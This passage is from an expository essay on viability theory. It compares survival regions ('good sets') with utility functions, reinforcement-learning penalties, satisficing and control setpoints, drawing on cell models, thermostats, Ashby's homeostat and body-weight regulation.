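Near the upper limit, the saddle does not help predict whether a cell survives. For example, a cell at (15, 4) and a cell at (10, 9) both have concentrations that add up to 19, but only the first survives. In the first cell, *M*₁ falls faster than *M*₂ rises, so the sum drops and the cell settles at the stable equilibrium. In the second, the large amount of *M*₂ drives rapid production of *M*₁, which initially rises by about 0.53 per time unit while *M*₂ falls by only 0.22. The sum passes 20 in less than four time units, at roughly (11.7,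 8.3), and the cell bursts. Without the upper limit, the surplus *M*₂ would have decayed and this cell would also have reached the stable equilibrium.

The balance between production and decay determines the exact dividing line. On the edge where the sum is 20, decay removes 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of material per time unit, so the cell bursts if total production is above 1 and recovers if it is below. Production equals 1 at only one point on this edge, (14.836, 5.164). McShaffrey and Beer confirm that a cell at this point survives, which makes it a mortality point. Tracing the trajectory through this point backwards in time gives the border between the cells that burst and those that settle.

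To check the method, they sampled a million starting states with concentrations between 0 and 20 and simulated each for up to 800 time units. Inside the triangle, the starting states fall into four regions, one for survival and one for each of the three causes of death. The saddle's trajectories and the mortality manifold bound the region of survival. An ordering manifold that ends at the corner (0.1, 0.1) forms the boundary between the regions where death is due to lack of *M*₁ and lack of *M*₂.

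The limits of 0.1 and 20 are extrinsic, and McShaffrey and Beer do not present the model as a description of any real cell. Whether such limits can follow from the cell's own chemistry is a separate problem. The geometry does not depend on these numbers, but whether a cell survives from a given state does. If cells could tolerate a much larger sum, a cell at (10, 9) would survive.

### Adding movement and a second cell

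The second model puts the same cell on a line with one food more plentiful to the left and the other to the right. The cell moves towards the food for whichever molecule it has less of. Position adds a third dimension to the state without changing the limits, so one cell can survive while another with identical chemistry but a different position dies.

In this model, the states of starved cells form alternating bands, with cells in some bands dying from lack of *M*₁ and cells in others from lack of *M*₂. The bands connect because the ordering manifold twists around the trajectory on which both molecules run out together, although they look separate in a flat slice through the state space. McShaffrey and Beer also found two thin regions of death, next to the lower limits, that a million simulations in each of nine slices had missed. This is the paper's best evidence that the surfaces can reveal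 features that brute-force sampling does not.

The third model has two cells, with one molecule each and limits of 0.1 and 10. Together they can settle at (7.167, 4.707). The second cell can also live alone if its concentration is above 3.15 when it loses its neighbour. The pair's starting states that lead to exactly this threshold form a collapse manifold, which separates the cases in which only the first cell dies from those in which the second dies later.

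Without the second cell, the first cell starves if its concentration starts below 2.492. If it starts above 2.492, its concentration rises toward an equilibrium of about 12.4, and the cell bursts at 10. The second cell keeps the first alive by slowing its production. McShaffrey and Beer's equations multiply the first cell's production by a factor below 1 when the second cell is present and by exactly 1 when it is absent. They describe the influence as excitatory because, when the second cell is present, more of its molecule means faster production in the first.

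### The cost of more dimensions

For continuous systems, Saint-Pierre's algorithm replaces the state space with a grid of points. As Kittel and colleagues explain, it follows each available action from each point for a short time step, counts every grid point near the result as a possible successor, and then deletes points as before. Including nearby points allows for approximation errors, and the computed set converges to the true kernel as the grid spacing and time step shrink together at suitable rates.

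Algorithms that compute the answer on a grid can classify unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). Maidens and colleagues avoid this by first shrinking the good set by the greatest distance the system can travel in one time step. Every state their procedure keeps is then safe over the period computed, but the procedure also rejects some safe states.

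The larger problem is the number of grid points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives figures for a grid with 101 points along each axis. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion. The six-variable grid takes up several terabytes, even without any information about which action to choose. Trying every combination of control settings multiplies the work again. According to Maidens and colleagues, grids become infeasible in practice beyond three or four variables.

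The kernel is easier to compute when the system is linear and its limits are convex. For such systems, Maidens and colleagues represent whole sets by ellipsoids or by selected boundary points, and they computed a kernel for a 20-variable model of heat conduction. Living cells, however, are rarely linear. For systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, as a model with death does, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still reports that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

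McShaffrey and Beer's manifold method computes only the borders, so it needs no grid over the whole region. In two dimensions, one mortality point and one backward trajectory replace a million simulations. With *n* variables, the mortality points form a family of dimension *n* − 2. Sampling that family at 101 points per axis would take about 100 million trajectories for six variables. That is far fewer than the trillion simulations a full grid would need, but the number still grows exponentially with *n*. McShaffrey and Beer acknowledge that computing the borders in many dimensions is an open problem, and that chaotic dynamics may make them fractal.

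The model also requires a separate state space for every combination of organisms that might be alive, so *N* organisms require 2ᴺ state spaces, or more than a million for 20 organisms. Treating identical organisms as interchangeable would reduce this number, since only the number of survivors of each type would matter, but McShaffrey and Beer have not yet developed that version.

If the starting state is known and the agent's behaviour is already specified, one simulation shows whether the agent survives for as long as the simulation runs. The more demanding calculations are for someone who doesn't know the starting state exactly, wants to know how close it is to a fatal one, or still has to choose what the agent will do.

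## How does a good set differ from a utility function?

In the heated room from the last section, all three of the controller's actions are safe at 22 °C with no drift, so the good set does not rank them. A utility function usually would. Every good set still corresponds to a very simple utility function.

### A utility function with two values

The translation treats a whole trajectory as one outcome. Let *U* equal 1 if every state on the trajectory lies in *G*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises *U* keeps the system in *G* whenever it can. If chance plays a part, the expected value of *U* is the probability that the system never leaves *G*.

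A modeller can try to turn any utility function over trajectories into a good set by choosing a threshold and calling every trajectory above it acceptable, but this discards the differences between acceptable trajectories. The result may not be a good set, because a good set classifies states, not trajectories. For example, if the room has to reach 22 °C at some point, a room that has stayed at 20 °C for a thousand steps may still get there, so it has not yet failed in any state. If the room has to reach 22 °C within an hour, the modeller can add a clock and a record of past temperatures to the state, so that failure happens at a definite moment.

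*U* is the same for all trajectories that stay in the good set *G*, even if some cost more in heating. It also does not increase when the system moves further inside *G*, so all states in the viability kernel are equally good starting points.

Separate limits on several variables also prevent one from compensating for another. An ideal glucose level doesn't help an animal whose temperature is lethal, but it could make up for the temperature in a utility function that adds up a score for each variable. A good set can still allow some trade-offs, depending on its shape. McShaffrey and Beer's model cell bursts when its two concentrations add up to more than 20, so it can tolerate more of one molecule if it has less of the other.

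### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do, or even could, make the calculations that maximising utility requires. In Simon's simplest alternative, an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might be satisfied with any price over $15,000. If an option has several aspects, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, each has its own threshold, and the option is satisfactory if it meets them all. The person never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon called this "satisficing".

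The thresholds define a region of satisfactory outcomes, much as survival limits define a region of states. *Satisficing Solutions to a Monetary Policy Problem* (Krawczyk and Kim, 2009) makes this connection explicit by using viability theory to look for monetary policies that are good enough. In an earlier paper for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Krawczyk argued that such policies are more robust than optimal ones to uncertainty about the economy, and that the approach suits loosely defined goals.

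Finding a satisfactory option can also take much less work than finding the best one. Simon tested this on two chess positions. By his rough estimate, eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ possible sequences, but finding a clearly winning position required examining fewer than 100. The saving depends on clearly winning positions being common enough to find.

One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both prices are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The two-valued function may also approximate well a utility function that rises steeply and then levels off.

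If offers arrive one at a time, the seller still needs a threshold. Simon showed that when the probabilities of future offers are known, the seller can calculate the best threshold by maximising the expected sale price. The threshold equals the price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and the seller has three days. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average. On the second day the seller should refuse $12,000, which raises the expected price to about $17,300. On the first day, then, the seller should accept only $20,000. Simon thought that sellers who didn't know the probabilities would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

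Simon's thresholds can also fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, but survival limits are less flexible. A food shortage may make an animal less choosy, but it doesn't change the glucose level below which its tissues starve.

### Adding up rewards step by step

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the most reward. The agent receives a reward at each step, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the step after that.

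Suppose the agent receives 1 for every step in *G* and 0 for every step outside it. A policy that stays in *G* forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a policy that spends even one step outside *G* earns less. If some policy is certain to stay in *G*, only such policies earn the maximum, so the best policies are the same under the rewards as under the good set.

This can change if no policy is certain to succeed. Suppose a risky policy survives forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails at once. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A second policy always survives for 12 steps and then fails permanently, which earns 10 × (1 − 0.9¹²), or about 7.2. An agent that maximises reward chooses the second policy, even though *U* is 0.5 for the risky policy and 0 for the second.

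With a discount factor of 0.99, the risky policy is worth 50 and the doomed one only about 11.4. But a doomed policy that lasted 69 steps would beat the risky one. If the system is finite and failure is permanent, then for any discount factor close enough to 1, the highest-valued policy will be one with the best chance of surviving forever. How close it has to be depends on the system.

Discounting causes this mismatch. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 the first time the system leaves *G*, with no discounting and no other rewards. Its expected total reward is then minus the probability of ever leaving *G*, which ranks policies exactly as *U* does. The state must record whether the system has already left, so that the agent is penalized only once.

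### How large must a penalty be?

Agents usually have some task besides staying in the good set *G*. Suppose leaving *G* gives a one-time reward of 15, while staying gives a total of 10. An agent that maximises reward will leave unless the penalty for leaving is more than 5. If the penalty arrives 20 steps after the reward, discounting at 0.9 per step reduces it to about 12 per cent of its size, so the penalty must be more than about 41 to keep the agent in *G*.

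*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty for failure exists for any deterministic system with an upper limit on how long a doomed state can take to fail. With a penalty above the threshold, every optimal policy that starts in the viability kernel stays there and does the task as well as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not change these optimal policies, because they never fail. In practice, however, a very large penalty can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

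The minimum penalty can grow exponentially with the time a doomed system takes to fail. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it hits the ground. If the shelf is one unit long, the robot's speed is 0.2, and a reward one time unit away is worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a fall lasting one time unit and about 295 for a fall lasting five. They conclude that it is better to penalise the earlier of two states that both lead to failure, which here means penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf rather than when it hits the ground.

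The required penalty also depends on the task reward. In one simulation, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it received a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while passing through that altitude on the way to failure. When it was rewarded only for settling at the right altitude, no penalty was needed, because it could get there from every state in the viability kernel. If there is no task reward, any penalty above zero is enough.

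These results apply when the agent must never fail. If the designer accepts some risk, there may be no penalty that reliably produces the right behaviour. In another of their examples, an agent can either stay safe or take a profitable action that leads to failure, which it is allowed to do with a probability of up to 10 per cent. The best policy always takes this action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose 10 per cent over 100.

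A common training technique gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such an agent perfectly safe, because it takes every action with some nonzero probability. But a large enough penalty can make the probability of an unsafe action as small as the designer likes. A finite penalty is enough to make the agent perfectly safe if the trained agent always takes its most probable action.

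Unlike *U*, the bonus also gives the agent a reason to stay away from the edge of the good set. For a safe policy, the bonus at each step is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. In the heated room, this maximum is about 1.1 at 22 °C with no drift, where all three actions are safe, and zero at 24 °C with a drift of +1, where only one action is safe.

The 2025 paper tests this with a simulated pendulum that earns more reward for leaning closer to 40°, an angle it is too weak to hold, and fails if it leans beyond 90°. Agents trained with a larger bonus held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. But with a simulated hopping robot, a large bonus sometimes produced an agent that stayed safe by standing still instead of hopping.

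### Goals that no reward can express

The penalty results show that rewards can often replace a good set. But Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step, cannot express some goals. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this for three types of task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In one type, the designer lists the acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal under it.

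Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and can take action *a* or *b* in each. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Together, they use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable policies, so the two pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

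A good set has the same difficulty, because every combination of state and action occurs in some acceptable policy and so cannot count as a failure. Adding the agent's previous action to the state solves the problem for both approaches, since a good set or a reward can then require the new action to be different. The example is therefore not evidence that good sets can express more than rewards.

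The theorem's negative result doesn't apply to a good set *G* if some policy can keep the system in *G* with certainty. If the system starts in *G*, a reward of 0 inside *G* and −1 outside makes every policy that is certain to stay in *G* optimal and every other policy worse. The same reward function works in any environment where such a policy exists. For the broader tasks that Abel and colleagues study, two environments may each have a suitable reward function even though no single one works for both. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for finite environments, finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

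*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. The earlier choice between a risky policy and a doomed one involves an attitude to risk, because *U* depends on the chance of earning the full 10 rather than on the average reward.

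### Rewards based on the body's needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a model that falls between a good set and an ordinary utility function. Like Ashby, they start with physiological variables such as temperature and glucose. But they give each variable an ideal value, and measure how far the body is from the ideal by a quantity called drive:

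*D* = (|*h*₁* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*),

where *h*₁ is the present value of the first variable and *h*₁* is its ideal value. The numbers *n* and *m* determine how quickly drive increases with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive.

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that is 4 units short of food has a drive of 16. One unit of food reduces this to 9, for a reward of 7. If the animal is only 2 units short, the same food gives a reward of 3. If it is 4 units short of both food and water, the food reduces its drive from about 22.6 to 18.4, for a reward of about 4.3. The model therefore agrees with findings that hungrier rats work harder for food and that one strong need can suppress interest in others.

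Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximising discounted rewards minimises the discounted total of drive over time. In discrete steps with a discount factor of *γ*, the rewards add up to

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting drive *D*₀, so it earns the most by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last drives. Going from a deficit of 4 straight to 0 earns 16, and so does going from 4 to 6 and then to 0, because the animal loses 20 and then gains 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns only 12.4.

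Discounting therefore helps this model avoid dangerous detours, although earlier it made the doomed policy look attractive. But the deterrent is weak. Even if a deficit of 6 were fatal, the detour would score only 3.6 lower than the direct path, and some other reward could easily outweigh that difference, whereas a viability limit would rule the detour out.

Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals could learn to avoid lethal states without ever visiting them. Each step away from the ideal brings a punishment, so a long run of such steps is unlikely. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the ideal, and over 1,500 trials none got more than 61 units away. No distance was fatal in the simulation, but if 50 units had been, at least one agent would have died.

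Another difficulty is that the reward depends on the animal's estimate of how food or water will affect its body, and this estimate can be wrong. On this theory, saccharin is attractive because its taste makes an animal overestimate its nutritional value. The theory can also explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses the theory to explain why dopamine responses to sodium depend on its taste and on the animal's appetite for it.

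### When a ranking is still needed

A utility theorist can reply that good sets do without a ranking only when some option is certain to keep the system in *G*. Otherwise, a strict criterion rejects every option, whether its chance of failure is one in a million or nine in ten. Ranking the options by their probability of success solves this problem, but it is the same as maximising the expected value of *U*.

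Viability alone also can't decide between equally viable options. One answer is to put survival first and use a task reward to choose among the safest options. This works well when complete safety is possible. When some risk is unavoidable, it forbids even a tiny increase in danger, however large the benefit. Ashby's car passenger would have to stay at home unless the journey made survival more likely. A finite penalty for failure allows some added risk when the benefit is large enough. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 and a journey is worth 2, the journey is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the probability of failure.

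Simon doubted that people or animals generally have the weights needed for such comparisons. They can instead take the first satisfactory option they find, although their choice may then depend on the order in which they search. His doubt is a good reason not to assume that every agent has a detailed utility function, but it does not help a designer decide how much risk a robot should take to finish its task.

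An observer who only wants to know whether an existing agent succeeds has less need for a ranking, and doesn't have to decide which of several successful behaviours would have been best.

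## How does a good set differ from a setpoint?

Engineers usually give a controller a setpoint, such as 21 °C for a room that has to stay between 19 and 25. A setpoint can be treated as a good set that allows only one value. But many controllers never quite reach their setpoint, which often doesn't matter because the real goal is to stay within the wider range.

### Missing the target but staying in range

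In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) write *r* for the setpoint, *y* for the measured quantity and *e* = *r* − *y* for the error. In feedback control, the error determines the control signal, which changes *y* and so changes the error. A proportional controller makes the control signal a fixed multiple of the error, so the signal doubles when a room's temperature is twice as far from the setpoint.

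Suppose the setpoint is 21 °C and the room obeys

d*y*/d*t* = −(*y* − outside) + 9(21 − *y*).

The first term is heat exchange with the outside air. The second is the controller, which heats the room when it is below 21 °C and cools it when it is above. If it is 5 °C outside, the two terms balance at 19.4 °C, and the room stays there, 1.6 degrees below its setpoint. It can't stay at 21 °C because the error there is zero, so the heater is off and the room loses heat to the outside air.

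Engineers call this remaining gap the steady-state error. Here it is always a tenth of the difference between the setpoint and the outside temperature. A larger multiple, or gain, would shrink the gap, but in many systems it also causes oscillation. In an example from Åström and Murray, raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the steady-state error from 50 to 17 per cent of the change in setpoint, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

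If the good set is the range from 19 to 25 °C, the controller succeeds in this weather. From any starting temperature in the range, the room's temperature moves towards 19.4 °C and never leaves the range. If the good set contains only 21 °C, the same controller fails from every starting state.

The controller also fails the wider goal when the outside temperature falls below 1 °C, because the room then settles below 19 °C. Raising the setpoint to 22 °C lowers that threshold to −8 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, the room now settles at 20.3 °C, which is 1.7 degrees from the setpoint instead of 1.6, but further above the lower limit. The size of the error is therefore a poor measure of how well the controller keeps the room within the range.

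Integral action removes the steady-state error by adding a term proportional to the error accumulated over time. Åström and Murray prove this by supposing that the system settles with a non-zero error. The accumulated error would then keep growing and the control signal would keep changing, so the system would not have settled. In the room, when it is 5 °C outside, the accumulated term reaches 16, which exactly replaces the heat lost at 21 °C. This term is part of the agent's state. The joint state with a temperature of 21 °C and an accumulated term of 16 never changes, so it forms a regulating set even when 21 °C is the only good temperature.

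Setpoint control normally requires the system to approach the target from other states too. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, connect this to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety properties, which mean that bad things do not happen, and liveness properties, which mean that good things eventually do. Staying in a set is a safety property, and reaching a setpoint is a liveness property.

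A controller can have either property without the other. The proportional controller never reaches 21 °C but stays in range. With integral action, the room always returns to 21 °C eventually but may leave the range on the way. Suppose the outside temperature drops suddenly from 5 to −20 °C. If the accumulated term changes by only 0.1 per degree of error per unit of time, the room cools to about 18.5 °C before it recovers. If the term changes by 25, the room cools only to 19.2 °C.

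In *Automatic Control*, Hägglund (2021) introduces proportional control as a way to remove the oscillations of an on-off thermostat, and integral action as a way to remove the error that proportional control leaves. Someone who cares only that the temperature stays within a range may need neither. According to Åström and Murray, high-level controllers in large plants choose the setpoints that simpler controllers follow. A setpoint can therefore be an adjustable means of meeting a wider requirement.

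### Enforcing the limits directly

An engineer can also build the limits into the controller. Ames and colleagues start with a viable set, which they call a controlled invariant set, and describe it with a function *h* that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the room's lower limit, *h* could be *y* − 19.

By Nagumo's condition, *h* must not be falling when the system is on the boundary. This gives a controller no guidance until the system gets there. Forbidding *h* to fall anywhere would be too strict, because a room at 23 °C could then never cool to 22. A control barrier function is a function *h* for which, in every state, some available control signal satisfies

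d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the heater supplies power *u*, so that d*y*/d*t* = −(*y* − 5) + *u*. With *α*(*h*) = 5*h*, the inequality for the lower limit becomes *u* ≥ 90 − 4*y*.

| Room temperature (°C) | Least power allowed |
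|---|---|
| 22.5 or more | 0 |
| 21 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 19 | 14 |

At 19 °C, the required power exactly replaces the lost heat. The upper limit of 25 °C gives a similar inequality, *u* ≤ 120 − 4*y*. At 21 °C, any power from 6 to 36 is therefore acceptable, and the rule has no target temperature within the range.

Ames and colleagues use such inequalities to correct an existing controller as little as possible. If an occupant asks for a power of 20 at 21 °C, the correction doesn't change the request, but if the occupant turns the heating off, the correction raises the power to 6. *α* determines how early the correction intervenes. With 10*h* instead of 5*h*, it would never override the proportional controller in this weather.

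For systems that change in steps, *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the condition

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *η*) *h*(present state),

with *η* between 0 and 1. If *η* is 0.5, a room 2 degrees above its lower limit may lose at most one degree in the next step. If *η* is 1, the next state only has to be within the limits.

The method works only if the controller has enough power. A heater with a maximum of 13 cannot hold this room at 19 °C, whatever the choice of *α*. In other systems, such as the room with a slow concrete floor, a controller can protect only part of the range. Ames and colleagues find such a part by choosing an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and letting *h* be the smallest margin the system would have if the manoeuvre began now. For the concrete floor, the manoeuvre could be bringing the drift to zero one step at a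 time. From 22 °C with a drift of +3, the room would still reach 25 °C, one degree over its limit, so *h* is −1 and the state is unsafe. This manoeuvre happens to identify all 27 states in the viability kernel, but a worse one would identify fewer.

The inequality also applies outside the set, where it forces *h* to rise. At 18 °C it requires a power of 18, which warms the room. Ames and colleagues value this because noise or an inaccurate model can push a real machine past its limit.

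Adaptive cruise control combines a setpoint with a good set. The driver chooses a speed, but the car must also keep a minimum time gap from the vehicle ahead. Ames and colleagues write this limit as *h* = *D* − *τv* ≥ 0, where *D* is the distance to that vehicle, *τ* the minimum gap in seconds and *v* the car's speed. With a minimum gap of 2 seconds and a distance of 50 metres, the car may travel at no more than 25 metres per second, even if the driver has chosen 30. The controller is penalised for missing the chosen speed but may do so when necessary to keep the minimum gap, which it must always maintain.

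### Limits that trigger a search

All these controllers depend on the designer knowing which way the control signal pushes the system. Ashby imagined an automatic pilot with its connections to the ailerons reversed. After a small roll to one side, it would keep increasing the roll until the aeroplane crashed. He wanted a machine that would change its own connections in this situation.

Ashby called such a machine ultrastable. It has an ordinary feedback loop between the agent and its environment, and a slower one that changes the settings that determine how the agent reacts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes Ashby's definition, in which the settings change "when and only when these variables pass outside given limits". The new settings may be no better, but the machine keeps changing them until it finds some that hold the variables within the limits.

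Ashby built the homeostat to demonstrate this. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sends the others an electric current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which determine the direction and strength of its incoming currents. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. The four switches allow 390,625 combinations. With some, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they swing away faster and faster. When a magnet passes about 45°, its unit's switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back.

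In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, the switch moved, and the first new position happened to restore stability. After another reversal, three positions failed before the fourth worked. In a test with three units, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The machine became unstable and then reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again.

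The homeostat changes its settings when a magnet passes the 45° limit. Within that limit, a magnet's exact position doesn't affect the switches, so neither a magnet at 10° nor one at 40° prompts a search for new settings. The faster loop has a resting value, because under stable settings the magnets return to the centre. The homeostat therefore combines something like a setpoint with a region whose edge starts a search.

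An organism must start searching for new settings before it reaches a lethal limit, so Ashby placed the triggers closer to the normal values than the limits of survival are. Even then, a bad new setting may carry the system over the lethal limit before the next change. A homeostat with unstable settings would fail before it adapted if its good set ended at 45°, but it might find stable settings in time if the set ended at 60°.

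Ashby compared this search with the behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, when an experimenter drops carmine particles on it. It first bends aside, then reverses the beating of its cilia, contracts into its tube and finally swims away. It keeps changing its behaviour as long as the irritation lasts, as an ultrastable system would. But it usually tries the responses in roughly the same order, with the most disruptive last, which suggests an inherited repertoire more than a random search.

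Ashby pointed out that a stable linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correctly adjusted parameters, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one needs to specify only about six items. However, the ultrastable system has to find a stable setting by random trials, which can take a long time. If one setting in four is stable, it needs four trials on average, but if one in a million is stable, it needs a million. Ashby conceded that the principle is inadequate for large systems unless many variables stay constant for part of the time.

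### Does the body have setpoints?

A steady value is weak evidence of a setpoint. Hägglund's lecture notes describe body temperature as held constant at 37 °C, as though the body were a machine with a setpoint, but an uncontrolled system can also be steady. When it is 5 °C outside, the equation for the proportional controller simplifies to d*y*/d*t* = −10(*y* − 19.4). An unheated, badly insulated room surrounded by air at 19.4 °C could obey the same equation. The difference appears when conditions change. If the surrounding air cools by 10 degrees, the controlled room cools by 1 degree and the unheated room by 10.

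Researchers who study body weight have the same difficulty. A heavier body uses more energy, so weight can level off without any target. If a person uses 30 kilocalories per kilogram of body weight each day, their weight settles at 80 kg on a daily intake of 2,400 kilocalories and at 85 kg on 2,550. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* (2014) calls the resulting weight a settling point, which depends on diet, lifestyle and the person's constitution.

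The setpoint theory of body fat dates to animal research in the 1950s. According to the theory, the brain compares a signal of fatness with a reference level and adjusts appetite and energy use to correct the difference. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* (2020) collects evidence for active control. Rats on diluted food eat more and keep their normal weight. Animals overfed through a tube eat little until their weight returns to its earlier level, and two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. Passive settling does not explain such a large fall in appetite. The review also notes that a gain of 10 kg in midlife amounts to an error of only about 0.2 per cent of the energy eaten. This is less persuasive evidence for active control, because passive settling would also keep the error small.

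The main alternative to a setpoint for body fat has two intervention points. The body resists losing fat below the lower point and gaining it above the upper one, but does little in between. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, argue that this fits everyday experience better. Americans gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kg over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterward, although a strong setpoint should reverse the gain.

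Speakman and Elmquist also cite evidence about leptin, a hormone from fat tissue. Hunger rises sharply when leptin falls during fasting, but extra leptin has only a modest effect on people who already have enough. Supporters of a setpoint explain this modest effect as "leptin resistance", a fault in the control system. A model with two intervention points doesn't require a fault, because leptin's main role would be to signal the risk of starvation at the lower point.

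The evidence for the upper point is weaker. Speakman and Elmquist suggest that predators once made excess fat dangerous, and that random mutations weakened the upper limit in some people after that danger receded. The overfeeding experiments suggest that something resists large weight gains, but *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* (2023) says that how the body enforces the upper point is completely unknown.

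The zone between the intervention points resembles a good set because the body treats all weights inside it alike. But the zone's edges lie inside the limits of survival. Like the homeostat's triggers, they start a response while the body is some way from death.

None of these models has won general acceptance. In *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) reported that studies of large populations gave no consistent evidence of biological control. In *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, Speakman and Hall (2023) listed seven competing models and called for experiments to decide between them. One of the seven explains weight by how much fat a given diet produces and how much an animal eats at a given level of fat. Weight settles where these two relationships agree. According to *Rules for body fat interventions based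 on an operating point mechanism* (2023), this model accounts for the results of many rodent experiments, including the finding that exercise reduces fat but increases eating.

Recent defences of the setpoint have made it more flexible. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* (2025) reports evidence that the setpoint can move upward after prolonged overeating. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* (2025) says that physiological setpoints are narrow ranges, not single values. With both changes, setpoint theory becomes hard to distinguish from a theory with two intervention points. The two still differ on how wide the range is and whether the body resists small changes within it.

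The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argued in 2007 that the body needs no single reference temperature. Shivering, sweating and changes in skin blood flow can each have their own threshold, and body temperature results from their combined effects. Fever is the best-known evidence for a temperature setpoint, because a feverish person may shiver at 38 °C while their temperature is still rising, as if the target had moved to 39. On Romanovsky's view, a fever raises the thresholds instead.

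Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term "allostasis", meaning stability through change, in 1988. They argued that the body adjusts its internal conditions in advance to suit expected demands. Blood pressure varies during the day with activity and arousal, and holding it constant would serve the body badly. Their argument counts more against fixed setpoints than against Cannon's homeostasis, which already allowed some variation.

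Anticipation can help keep the room in range. Suppose the heater has a maximum power of 20 and the outside temperature will drop to −3 °C for one unit of time. Even at full power, a room that starts at 21 °C will cool to about 18.5 °C and fall below its range. If the controller warms the room to 24 °C beforehand, the room will cool only to 19.6 °C and stay in range. Keeping the room at 24 °C all winter would also work, but it would waste heat in mild weather.

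## What if survival is uncertain or a matter of degree?

Warming a room before a cold spell helps only if the forecast is right. Suppose unpredictable weather gives the system a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the good set at every step, whatever has happened so far. The probability of staying inside is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for 1,000 steps, about 0.00005 for 10,000 steps, and zero forever. It is also zero forever for a much worse agent that has a 50 per cent chance of failing at every step, so both get the same score under the "forever" criterion.

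A system can have a positive probability of surviving forever only if its risk of failure at each step shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, the system has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever. An agent that keeps meeting the same hazards has zero probability of doing so, because its risk does not shrink.

### Surviving for long enough

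One alternative is to use the probability that the system stays in the good set for a fixed number of steps. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) uses this probability to extend the viability kernel to noisy systems. The stochastic viability kernel contains the starting states from which some policy has at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, of keeping the system in the good set until the final step.

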